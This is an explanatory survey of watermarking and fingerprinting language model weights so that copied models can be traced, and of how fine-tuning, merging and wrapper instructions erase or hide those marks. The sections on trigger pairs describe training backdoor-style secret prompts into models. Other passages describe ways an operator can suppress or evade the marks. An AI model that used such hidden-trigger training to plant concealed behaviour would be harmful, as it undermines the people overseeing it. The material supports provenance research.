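# Watermarking Language Model Weights for Model Attribution, and What Fine-Tuning Does to the Watermark

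## How a language model can be traced to its source

Model attribution is the task of deciding whether one language model is a copy of another or derives from it. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, change it and sell access to it. Once others have a developer's weights, the developer may want a way to show that someone else's model came from them.

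Developers can trace a language model to its source in two broad ways. They can add a weight watermark, which is a secret signal put into the weights before release. Or they can measure a non-invasive fingerprint, which is a property that sets the model apart even though nobody added it for that purpose.

Others can obtain a model's weights through leaks as well as through open release. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a case of each from 2024 in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and the head of the company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The same year, a team released a model named Llama3-V without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model they had derived it from. After public criticism, they acknowledged the violation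 and withdrew their model.

### A suspected copy behind a paid service

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a language model under a licence that forbids commercial use. Months later, another firm starts selling a coding assistant. The company suspects that the assistant runs on a fine-tuned copy of its model, one that the other firm trained further on its own data. The company cannot inspect the firm's servers, but it can open an account, send prompts and read the answers.

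In March 2026, the software company Cursor launched a paid coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by intercepting the application's traffic, which contained a model identifier with "kimi-k2p5" in it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes Cursor's further training. Cursor had not stolen the model. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor had access through an "authorized commercial partnership".

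The developer didn't need a watermark because Cursor had left the name in place. If an operator removes the name, an investigator has little to go on besides the model's behaviour. Even a perfect test would have shown only where Composer 2 came from, and Moonshot would still have had to check its contracts to know whether anyone had done wrong.

### Text, service and weights

Three different questions are easy to confuse here: which model wrote a given text, which model a given service uses, and which model a given set of weights derives from.

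To attribute text, an investigator starts with finished writing, such as an essay or a block of code, and may know nothing about how it was produced. Even correctly identifying the model that produced the text is weak evidence that anyone copied its weights. The firm in the example could have bought answers from an authorised host of the company's model and published them without ever holding the weights.

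An investigator testing a service can choose the prompts, but the operator controls everything between the model and the customer. It can add hidden instructions, filter answers, or send some requests to a different model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows how switching models can mislead a test that uses only text. Tian studied relays, which resell access to other companies' models, and had one model continue a conversation that another had begun. The second model imitated the style of the earlier turns. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet mid-conversation, a text classifier's detection rate for the substitute fell from 0.97 to 0.72. When a cheaper model from the same vendor took over, the rate fell from 0.87 to 0.54.

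*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a source of a model as any model from which it was derived through lighter customisation, including fine-tuning, quantization and changes of architecture. A model can therefore have several sources. If one developer fine-tunes model A into B, and another fine-tunes B into C, then both A and B are sources of C. A model made by merging two others has both as sources. A method that always names only the closest match will be partly wrong in these cases. Such cases are not rare, since Qiu and colleagues found lineages up to three steps deep among 455 fairly small models on Hugging Face.

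The company in the example ultimately wants to know which model the service's weights descend from. It can reach only the service, so it has to infer this from the service's answers.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and a confusion of names

The most common kind of weight watermark is a set of trigger pairs. The owner trains the model to give a fixed response to a secret prompt, and later sends that prompt to the suspect service. Many researchers call this a "fingerprint". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, point out that one team published the mechanism as "instructional fingerprinting" and another as "backdoor watermarking". Liu and colleagues call anything the owner inserted a watermark, whatever its inventors named it, while Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" as the general term, with "invasive" and "intrinsic" varieties. The chapters below follow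 Liu and colleagues because their usage is less confusing.

To check a watermark, the owner uses a secret key to look for a signal chosen in advance. To check a fingerprint, an investigator takes the same measurements from the suspect model and the claimed source, then checks whether they are more alike than unrelated models would be. Fingerprinting therefore works on models that have already been released, even if their developers never thought about copying. But similarity comes in degrees. Two teams that train similar architectures on similar data may end up with similar models, so the investigator has to know how similar such models can be before drawing any conclusion.

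Either kind of evidence may require access to the weights. White-box verification examines the suspect's weights or internal activity directly, while black-box verification relies only on the suspect's answers to prompts. Grey-box access falls between the two, with a service exposing limited internal information such as the probabilities of its next tokens. Cheng, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *VertMark* that black-box methods are the practical choice because copiers usually sell access through an interface and do not disclose their weights. This is true at the start of a dispute, but white-box methods become useful if the suspect has published its own weights, as the Llama3-V team did, or if a court orders an inspection.

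### What the weights do, and where a text watermark sits

Most of a model's weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. At each step, the model converts the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by these matrices, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software then draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the next step. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them in each step.

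Most text watermarks act on this last stage. The sampling software uses a secret key to bias the choice of tokens, for example toward a "green" part of the vocabulary, and a detector with the same key can find the bias in the finished text. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues noted in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that closed services already use such watermarks at large scale.

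Watermarks added during sampling do not help the company in the example. The firm that copied the weights runs its own sampling software, which draws from the model's unaltered probabilities, so its answers contain no watermark. The firm does not need to attack the watermark and may not even know that the company's service used one. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls these methods inapplicable to open models. For a watermark to be copied along with the weights, the owner has to change the weights themselves.

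### What people do to a model after release

People who download a model rarely leave it unchanged. Most of their changes have ordinary purposes, but these changes can damage a watermark even when no one means to remove it.

Full fine-tuning continues the training on new data. After each batch of examples, the training software adjusts every weight slightly to make the desired output more likely. Nothing in this process protects an existing watermark, and the signal fades if the new data alter the weights that carry it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested durability only under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example texts, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) was much less common for open models. Composer 2 went through both, and a Cursor executive said publicly that about three quarters of the total computing was done after the Kimi base. A watermark that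 survives a short supervised run might not survive such extensive further training.

**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original matrices alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is an original matrix, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, B and A together hold only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of that. The model's behaviour depends on the sum, so LoRA can hide a watermark that shows only in the model's answers, even though W is unchanged.

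**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit format, for example, limits each weight to one of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small block of weights. Two weights that differed slightly may become equal, which mainly endangers watermarks that consist of very small differences.

**Pruning** sets some weights to zero, typically those that seem to matter least to the output. Structured pruning removes entire rows, columns or layers. The model then usually needs more fine-tuning to recover, which exposes a watermark to a second change.

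**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest version takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights, α × (model 1) + (1 − α) × (model 2). If watermarking raised a certain weight by 0.02, an equal merge with the unmarked original halves that rise to 0.01. If both parents descend from the marked release, both carry the watermark and the loss can be smaller. A common variant, SLERP, moves along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. Another, TIES, trims each parent's changes and resolves conflicts where one parent raised a weight and the other lowered it. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face.

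Someone can also train a new model to imitate an existing model's answers without copying its weights, which is called distillation. A signal in the answers may carry over to the new model, but a signal that exists only in the original model's parameters cannot.

### Error rates, and why accusations need a low one

A test for copying usually gives a score, and the investigator picks a threshold above which a model counts as a match. In a hypothetical trial on nine models of known origin, the four derived from the source score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five unrelated models score 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

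With a threshold of 0.5, the test catches three of the four derived models, a true positive rate (TPR) of 75%. It also flags one of the five unrelated models, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero, but it also lowers the TPR to 50%. Because changing the threshold can improve one rate while worsening the other, researchers often report the TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 1%.

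The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Here the derived model scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. However, accusing a competitor of copying depends on the result at a single threshold, which the AUC doesn't show. In this small example, the AUC is 0.85, but ruling out false alarms means missing half of the derived models.

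An owner who screens many services, few of which run a copy, needs a test with a very low FPR. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 services run a copy, and the test has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The owner would find 9 copies but also flag about 10 of the 990 innocent services, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong. An FPR of 0.1% would reduce the false accusations to about one. Confirming an FPR this low requires testing many unrelated models, because a test that flags none out of 100 could still have a true FPR of almost 3%.

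For a text watermark, an FPR of 1% normally refers to single texts, so the detector would flag about 5 of 500 answers from an unrelated service. If a copy's watermark had faded to a TPR of 20%, the detector would flag about 100 of 500. A signal that is weak in any one answer can therefore be strong evidence about a service, provided that the errors on different answers are largely independent.

An error rate applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured. Tian calibrated tests on fresh conversations and then applied them to long ones, where some flagged honest models up to 100% of the time. To fix this, Tian compared each reply with the claimed model's replies to the same conversation, which lowered the false positive rate to 0.056 on two closed models. That may be low enough for deciding which services to examine further, but the test still flags about one honest case in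 18.

Qiu and colleagues criticise existing provenance tests for using thresholds without proven control of errors. Their method returns a list of likely sources, with a guaranteed limit on how often it omits a true one. An accused firm would care more about the opposite mistake, where the list includes an unrelated model.

### What makes a good mark

Researchers judge watermarks and fingerprints by broadly the same criteria, under varying names.

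| Criterion | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | The owner can reliably find the signal | Effectiveness (Xu and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues) |
| Harm to the model | Loss of ability or text quality due to the mark | Harmlessness (Xu and colleagues); fidelity (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Durability | The signal remains after changes to the weights | Robustness (Xu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) |
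| Secrecy | Outsiders cannot find the signal | Stealthiness (Xu and colleagues); invisibility (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Resistance to false claims | Unrelated models do not match, and others cannot forge a match | Reliability and unforgeability (Cheng and colleagues) |

Papers use the names of these requirements differently. Cheng and colleagues count a watermark as effective only if it is still detectable after fine-tuning for a new task, which Xu and colleagues would treat as part of robustness. "Robustness" is also the usual word for whether a text watermark survives when a person edits or paraphrases the text. Gloaguen and colleagues introduced "durability" as a separate requirement, that the watermark survive changes to the model. A watermark can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

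Improving a mark in one respect often makes it worse in another. A stronger signal is easier to detect and may last longer, but it may also harm the model more or be easier for an outsider to notice. Fingerprints don't harm the model because they don't change it, but Liu and colleagues warn that checking them can take thousands of queries or comparisons with many candidate sources.

Resistance to false claims covers both accidents and fraud. A low false positive rate (FPR) guards against accidents but offers little protection against a dishonest claimant who searches for prompts that someone else's model already answers conveniently, then presents them as a secret watermark.

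## Secret prompts with fixed answers: Instructional Fingerprinting and Scalable Fingerprinting

An owner checks trigger pairs by sending the secret prompts and counting the expected answers. The method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone plants examples in a model's training data so that a hidden trigger changes the model's output. Researchers first used trigger pairs to check ownership of image classifiers and smaller language models that classify text. Some early text triggers were very short, such as the rare token "cf", and worked badly on models that write text. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested "cf" on 11 such models, and further training completely removed the mark from ten.

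### Building the pairs and training them in

Xu, Wang and colleagues suspected that triggers of only a few tokens were too short to form a lasting link with the answer, so they wrote theirs as full instructions. In most of their experiments they used ten secret prompts, all with the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each prompt contains a long jumble of characters from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random entries in the model's vocabulary. In the Simple Template, the word "FINGERPRINT" follows the jumble, and the model must give the answer. In the Dialogue Template, a user asks an assistant to decrypt the same jumble and hints that it is a fingerprint message, and the assistant replies that, based on its fingerprint, the message is "hedgehog".

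Training only on nonsense can damage a model, so the owner adds five ordinary instructions with sensible answers for every trigger pair. Ten pairs make 60 training examples in total. Marking a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor.

The owner can train the pairs into the model in two main ways, which lead to very different tests. In full training, the owner adjusts all of the model's weights until it gives the right answers. To check a suspect model, the owner then only has to send it the ten prompts and read the replies.

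In the adapter version, the owner trains only the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token, and a small extra module called an adapter. The owner publishes the model but keeps the adapter private. To check a suspect model, the owner combines its embedding table with the private adapter and the remaining weights of the original release, then sends the secret prompts to this hybrid. The test requires the suspect's weights, so the owner cannot run it on a model available only through a paid service. The hybrid also leaves out most of what the suspect's developer changed. If that developer used LoRA on the usual layers, the embedding table is still as the owner released it, so the test cannot fail.

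### What survived in Instructional Fingerprinting

To imitate copiers, Xu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ten of the 11 marked models on each of five instruction datasets: Alpaca, Alpaca-GPT4, ShareGPT, NI v2 and Dolly 2. The datasets held 15,000 to 52,000 examples, and each run made three passes through its dataset. They fine-tuned the remaining model, Vicuna, on 73,000 ShareGPT conversations. In the adapter version, every pair survived on all 11 models. The abstract's statement that the mark persists through fine-tuning is based on this result, which applies only to suspect models whose weights the owner can obtain.

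The version that works through a service did much worse at first. With the Simple Template and full training, only 32% to 44% of the pairs survived on ten of the eleven models, and 78% survived on the other, mT5. Marking the models also lowered their scores on standard tests.

Two changes fixed most of this. The first was the Dialogue Template, which was easier to learn because it looked more like ordinary text. The second was to train the model only on the answer, not on the random characters before it, since learning to predict those is not useful. With both changes, Xu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three datasets each. All the pairs survived in 11 of the 12 cases, and 75% survived in the other, an Amber model trained on Alpaca-GPT4. The pairs also survived LoRA fine-tuning. Average scores on 24 ordinary tasks rose slightly after marking, perhaps because of the added instructions.

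The improved version was somewhat less secret. After fine-tuning on Dolly 2, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave the secret answer, "hedgehog", to 35.7% of prompts that resembled the real ones but contained different jumbles. It had partly learned to give that answer to anything that looked like a fingerprint message. Accidental discovery still seems unlikely, because when four marked models each wrote 2,000 texts from an empty prompt, the answer appeared in only one text.

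The ten pairs are also weaker evidence than ten unrelated pairs would be, because they all share an answer and a format. Whatever makes a model give or fail to give the answer to one prompt will probably affect the other nine too.

### Choosing answers that are unusual but plausible

A service can easily block a prompt full of jumbled characters, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, wanted prompts that look like normal text. They wanted thousands of them because an owner who shows a prompt and its answer as evidence may reveal the pair, and other operators can then filter it out. In the worst case, each pair works only once. With 24,576 pairs, an owner could run 24 tests of 1,024 pairs without repeating any.

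To write a prompt, Nasery and colleagues pick one of the 10,000 most common English words and ask a language model for a sentence that starts with it. They keep about the first 16 tokens, which often leaves the sentence unfinished. One of their examples is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", which most models would continue with "in" but the marked model has to continue with "as".

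The choice of answer matters more than the choice of prompt. Earlier researchers picked the answer at random from the whole vocabulary. Training a model to follow a normal sentence with a random word has to change its usual behaviour so much that it damages other abilities. A very likely answer would not show that a model is marked, since unmarked models would give it too.

Nasery and colleagues look for a middle way with a method they call Perinucleus sampling, after the region just outside a cell's nucleus. It has four steps:

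1. The unmarked model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The owner ranks the tokens from most to least likely.
3. The owner goes down the list until the probabilities add up to at least 0.8. These tokens form the "nucleus".
4. The owner picks one of the next three tokens at random as the secret answer.

Suppose the six most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.12, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The first three add up to 0.82, so they form the nucleus, and the owner picks the answer from the other three. Across all the pairs, the unmarked model gave the chosen answer an average probability of 0.014.

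### Training in 24,576 pairs, and what it cost

The owner then trains Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, to give the chosen answers. Two safeguards limit the damage. After each training step, the owner pulls the weights most of the way back toward the original model:

new weights = 0.25 × updated weights + 0.75 × original weights

The owner also fills a quarter of the training data with text that the original model wrote, to help preserve the model's normal behaviour.

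Nasery and colleagues measured how much fingerprinting lowered a model's score on OpenLLM, an average of six tests that cover general knowledge, school science, mathematics and common sense. They report no significant drop with 24,576 pairs, though they show that score only as a point on a graph. On three other models, Gemma-9B, Mistral-7B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, they report a loss of about 5% of the original score. When the pairs instead used English prompts and random answers, the score fell markedly after only 256 pairs.

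They give exact scores for 1,024 pairs, along with the share of pairs that survived fine-tuning on Alpaca:

| Type of answer | Safeguards used | OpenLLM score | Pairs surviving fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unusual but plausible | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unusual but plausible | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The better choice of answer improves both the benchmark score and fingerprint survival. The safeguards raise the benchmark score but reduce survival, because they keep the model from learning the pairs as strongly. Nasery and colleagues chose the settings with the best benchmark score, so their main results don't show the most durable fingerprints the method can produce.

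A model trained on 8,192 pairs retained more than 60% of them, or over 4,900, after the same fine-tuning. As the number of pairs rises, the model learns each one less firmly and a smaller share survives, but the total number of survivors still grows. For the full 24,576 pairs, the paper again plots the survival rate but doesn't give the figure. The fine-tuning was fairly light, at two passes through Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples. Researchers at ETH Zurich later retested Scalable Fingerprinting and Instructional Fingerprinting, and both usually failed after fine-tuning.

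An owner with many pairs can also give each customer's copy its own set, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the customer who leaked it. Customers might pool their copies, compare the answers and hide any that differ. To counter this, Nasery and colleagues assign each pair to a random selection of the copies, so that some pairs are present in every copy the colluding customers hold. In an experiment with 2,048 copies and three colluding customers, they could almost always identify at least one of the three once each copy held about 500 pairs.

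### How many matches are enough

Plausible answers sometimes come up by chance, so the owner has to decide how many matches count as proof. Suppose the owner sends 1,024 prompts, and an unmarked model has a 10% chance of matching each one, independently of the others. The expected number of matches is 1,024 × 0.1, or about 102. The standard deviation, or how much the count typically varies, is the square root of 1,024 × 0.1 × 0.9, which is 9.6.

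A threshold of 150 matches is about five standard deviations above the average for an unmarked model, which would reach it slightly less than twice in a million tests. A freshly marked model matches nearly all 1,024 prompts, so fine-tuning could destroy up to 874 pairs, or 85%, and the model would still pass the test. Fine-tuning on Alpaca destroyed about 236, leaving 788.

The 10% figure is realistic and probably cautious. Nasery and colleagues ran their 1,024 prompts through several unmarked public models, and most of these models gave the secret answer a probability below 0.1 on most prompts. It is harder to guarantee that matches are independent, because an unrelated model's usual phrasing might match many of the secret answers at once. If the prompts behaved like 256 groups of four, in which all four match or none do, the standard deviation would double to 19.2. A threshold of 150 would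 then be only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and close to one in a hundred unmarked models would cross it.

There is a stricter way to set the threshold that avoids both assumptions. The owner chose each answer at random from three candidates and kept the choice secret. Whatever an unrelated model tends to say, its chance of hitting the right candidate is therefore at most one in three. Nasery and colleagues use this to put a limit on the false positive rate (FPR):

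FPR ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

Here M is the number of prompts, m is the threshold and k is the number of candidates. With 1,024 prompts and three candidates, a threshold of 426 keeps the FPR below one in a million. Fine-tuning could then destroy up to 598 pairs without making the test fail, and the 788 that survived fine-tuning on Alpaca are well above the threshold. The guarantee holds only if the owner chose at random. To prove this to others, the owner can derive the choices from a secret key, as in the earlier Chain and Hash scheme.

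Nasery and colleagues also tested the decision rule on 14 unmarked models and six marked ones. Even ten prompts separated the two groups fairly well. But 14 unmarked models are too few to confirm a low false positive rate, so the calculation above is better support for an accusation than this experiment.

Instructional Fingerprinting needs far fewer matches, since an unmarked model is very unlikely to answer a jumbled prompt with the Japanese word for hedgehog. In most of their tests, Xu, Wang and colleagues nevertheless set a stricter standard than necessary by requiring all ten pairs to match.

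### Why memorised pairs can outlast further training

The fine-tuning examples don't contain the secret prompts, so fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to change its secret answers. Those answers change only when training on other prompts happens to affect them.

The side effects should be smaller if the new data look less like the secret prompts. Nasery and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned a marked model on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems. The model lost fewer pairs than it did on Alpaca, which has more everyday language, even though MathInstruct is about four times larger. Prompts made of random words also survived better than English prompts when both had random answers. The strangest prompts therefore last longest, but they are also the easiest to filter out.

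A pair can also weaken without disappearing. If the service always outputs the most probable token, the secret answer's probability could drop from 0.9 to 0.4 with no visible effect, as long as no other token is more probable. The pairs that disappeared in the experiments were mostly those that the marked model had learned least firmly before fine-tuning. Survival fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of Alpaca examples, so each doubling of the data removed about the same number of pairs.

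### How a change of answering style can hide the pairs

The owner's test checks how an answer begins, and in Scalable Fingerprinting it checks only the first token. Suppose the other firm has trained its coding assistant to open every reply with a short plan, or to point out when a user's sentence is unfinished. If the owner sends the line about proteins, the assistant might reply that the message seems to have been cut off. The model may still associate that sentence with "as", but the reply no longer shows it. Fine-tuning on unrelated data can therefore suppress many pairs at once by changing how the model starts its answers.

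The closest measurement concerns hidden instructions, which change a model's style without changing its weights. When Nasery and colleagues wrapped each prompt in extra instructions, the share of the 1,024 pairs that matched fell from 99.2% to 55.1%. That is about 564 matches, which would still pass either threshold above. When they repeated the marking and included a variety of such instructions in the training, the share that matched under the wrapper rose to 98.5%.

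This repair covers the kinds of instructions the owner thought to include. It may not help against a style that the copier trains into the weights, and Nasery and colleagues leave combinations of attacks to future work. If wrapping and fine-tuning had independent effects, about 42% of the pairs (some 430 of 1,024) would survive both, just enough to pass the stricter threshold.

An owner could also look for the secret answer anywhere in the reply instead of only at the start. But a common word like "as" appears in most long replies, so chance matches would be far more frequent. A rare word, such as the Japanese word for "hedgehog", would work much better.

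### MergePrint: practising for a merge

Merging a marked model with another model can erase trigger pairs because it shrinks the weight changes that encode them. Nasery and colleagues merged a marked Llama-3.1-8B in equal parts with the unmarked chat version of the same model, and 61% of 1,024 pairs survived. When the marked model made up a fifth of the mix, about 11% survived.

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2025), in *MERGEPRINT*, prepare the mark for this in advance. The owner can't know which models a copier will add, but can imitate the weakening effect by mixing the marked model with the public base model it came from:

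practice model = base + α × (marked model − base)

When α is 0.1, the practice model keeps only a tenth of the difference between the two. The owner adjusts the marked model until even the practice model gives the secret answer.

A search program first looks for a prompt that already makes the answer fairly likely in a diluted model, but not in the base model. The weights then need only a small change, which took 18 training steps in the experiments. The whole process took less than ten minutes. On a mathematics model called WizardMath-7B, benchmark scores moved by 0.15 points on average, compared with 0.92 for Instructional Fingerprinting. The resulting prompt is a nonsensical string of 174 characters, unlike the natural prompts of Scalable Fingerprinting.

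Yamabe and colleagues merged the marked WizardMath with Llama 2's chat model by several methods and could still detect the mark when WizardMath made up only 10% of the mix. When they merged models in equal parts, the mark survived in mixes of up to six models. Under the TIES method, it disappeared when they added a seventh, Swallow-7B, a model with further training in Japanese.

In the same tests, Instructional Fingerprinting had nearly vanished once the marked model's share fell to 50%. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ForgetMark* that 87.5% of Instructional Fingerprinting's pairs still worked after an equal merge of two Mistral models. The two teams merged different models, so a single figure for how well a mark survives merging can mislead.

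Training a mark to survive merging also seems to help it survive fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca, MergePrint's success rate stayed at 100%, while Instructional Fingerprinting's fell to 34%. A mark that works at a tenth of its strength can probably fade further before it fails. Unlike the survival rates above, the rate Yamabe and colleagues report measures how often repeated tries of one secret prompt produced the answer, so 100% means that one pair worked every time.

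That prompt is also sensitive to small changes. Replacing 10% of its characters at random cut the success rate to 13%, and replacing 20% cut it to zero. Yamabe and colleagues present this as a strength, because outsiders cannot guess the prompt. But a service that cleans up odd characters before passing a message to the model might accidentally disable the mark.

### ForgetMark: removing answers instead of adding them

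Xu, Zhang and colleagues instead have the owner make the model forget a set of facts and later check whether a suspect model has the same gaps. GPT-4 proposes 500 ordinary questions with specific answers, and the owner keeps the 100 that the model answers most consistently. LoRA training then makes those answers very unlikely. Training also uses nine ordinary examples for every question to protect the model's other abilities. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over 18 tasks fell from 0.640 to 0.631.

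The questions read like normal text and have no fixed answer for an outsider to find. The owner counts a question as a match if the suspect model gives the original answer a probability below 0.001. If the service doesn't reveal probabilities, the owner instead checks whether the reply shares almost no wording with the original answer.

Fine-tuning weakens this mark more directly, because the model can recover what it forgot. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained a marked Mistral-7B on UltraChat, a collection of conversations. The share of matching questions, judged by probability, fell from 100% to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000. When judged by wording alone, the share ended at 18%. Merging did less harm. All 100 questions still matched after an equal merge with Mistral's chat model, but the share fell to 11% under one merging method when the marked model made up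 20% of the merge.

Unlike trigger pairs, the wording test counts a suspect as a match when it fails to give the expected answer, and a model can fail for many reasons. A service that refused the questions or replied in another language would look like a marked copy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds on unmarked models so that false alarms were close to zero, but this does not cover an operator whose instructions change the style of every reply. Such an operator would hide a real copy from a trigger-pair test, but could make an unrelated model look like a copy under ForgetMark.

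### Prompt2Fingerprint: marks on demand

In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the work of marking many copies of a model, each for a different customer, by training a second network, the generator, to produce the marks. The owner types a description such as "if you receive this jumble, output this phrase", and the generator produces a set of LoRA matrices in a single pass. Adding these matrices to the model's weights makes it behave as described, without separate training for each mark. The prompt-and-answer pairs resemble those of Instructional Fingerprinting.

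The generator was trained on 1,988 descriptions. For 300 new ones, at least 96% of the marks worked on each of 15 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Training a generator takes 25 to 120 hours on one graphics processor, and each base model needs its own generator. Instructional Fingerprinting could mark a model in under a minute, though on a faster processor, so the generator saves computing time only if an owner needs well over a thousand marks.

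To test durability, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ten marked versions of each model for three passes through the data. They used Alpaca for the base models and ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, for the chat models. Afterwards, 146 of the 150 versions still passed, including at least nine of the ten for every model.

However, the test was easy to pass. The researchers sampled 100 replies to the secret prompt and 100 replies to a plain request for the fingerprint message, then scored how closely each reply resembled the target phrase. A version passed if the two sets of scores differed by more than chance would explain, at the 5% level, so it could pass without producing the exact phrase. Even an unmarked model may respond differently to a jumble and to a plain request. The 146 passes therefore show that the secret prompt still had an effect, but not that an owner could rely on getting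 the agreed answer.

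## A text watermark trained into the weights

A trigger pair shows only when the owner sends the secret prompt. An owner can also watermark everything the model writes by training it to prefer words selected by a secret key. Any answer of reasonable length then counts as evidence, so the owner doesn't need secret prompts, which can be used up or filtered out by a hostile operator. But fine-tuning affects this watermark more directly than it affects a trigger pair, because every sentence in the new training data is an example of text without the watermark.

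### The red-green rule

Weight watermarks of this kind usually copy a text watermark that normally runs in the sampling software. The best known is the red-green watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Each new token takes five steps:

1. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software combines the secret key with the previous token, known as the context, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
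3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a fixed boost δ to the logit of every green token.
5. The software converts the logits to probabilities and draws a token.

The same key and context always give the same split, so anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone. The split changes with the context, so a word can be green after one word and red after another.

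The conversion in the last step raises e to the power of each logit, so a boost of δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens held 25% of the probability, the boost raises their share to 71%. But if one red token held 99% and the green tokens held the other 1%, the boost raises the green share to only about 7%. The model can therefore still write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red, which a stricter version of the rule would forbid.

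This leniency means that predictable text carries little watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite a line of code that adds up the numbers in an array, where the first few tokens almost determine the rest. Much of what a coding assistant writes is this predictable, so an owner testing one for the watermark would do better to ask it for prose.

### Counting green tokens

To test a text, the owner rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without the key should hit a green token about a share γ of the time. The z-score measures how far the count lies above that, in standard deviations:

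z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, the expected number of green tokens is 50 and the standard deviation is √37.5, or 6.12. If the text has 90 green tokens, then z = (90 − 50) / 6.12 = 6.5.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts with a z-score above 4, which would wrongly flag about three in 100,000 unmarked texts. A 200-token text needs at least 75 green tokens to be flagged. With a threshold of 1.645, it needs only 61, but 5% of unmarked texts are flagged.

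These error rates assume that each token is independently green or red, which is not true of repeated text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an unmarked article that repeats the name twenty times gains twenty green tokens from one chance assignment. Counting each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens only once corrects this.

### Teaching a model to follow the rule

Copying a model's weights does not copy the software that applies the red-green rule. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that the model itself can learn the rule through what they call watermark distillation. A student model is trained to imitate a teacher model whose sampling software applies the watermark. The student, often a copy of the same model, learns to assign higher probabilities to the green tokens, so ordinary sampling from it produces watermarked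 text.

The student can learn in two ways. In the first, the teacher writes a large number of watermarked texts, and the student learns to predict them token by token. Training lowers this loss:

L(sampling) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token xₜ after all the tokens before it. The loss falls as the student gives more probability to the teacher's tokens, an unusually large share of which are green.

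In the second, the student sees the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step, after the boost. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L(KL) = Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) × log(qₜ(v) / pₜ(v))

Here qₜ(v) is the probability that the watermarked teacher gives to token v at step t, and pₜ(v) is the student's. Suppose a step has only two possible tokens, one green and one red, and the unmarked model gives each a probability of 0.5. With δ = 2, the teacher gives the green token 0.88 and the red token 0.12. A student that still gives each 0.5 has a loss of 0.33 at this step, and the loss reaches zero when its probabilities match the teacher's.

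The KL method requires the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary, both of which an owner has. Its training texts can be unmarked because the teacher's probabilities supply the watermark. The sampling method works even if the student is a different kind of model, but the teacher has to generate the training texts first. Gu and colleagues generated 640,000 of them with Llama 2 7B, each 256 tokens long. For the KL method, they trained for 5,000 steps on about 164 million tokens of web text.

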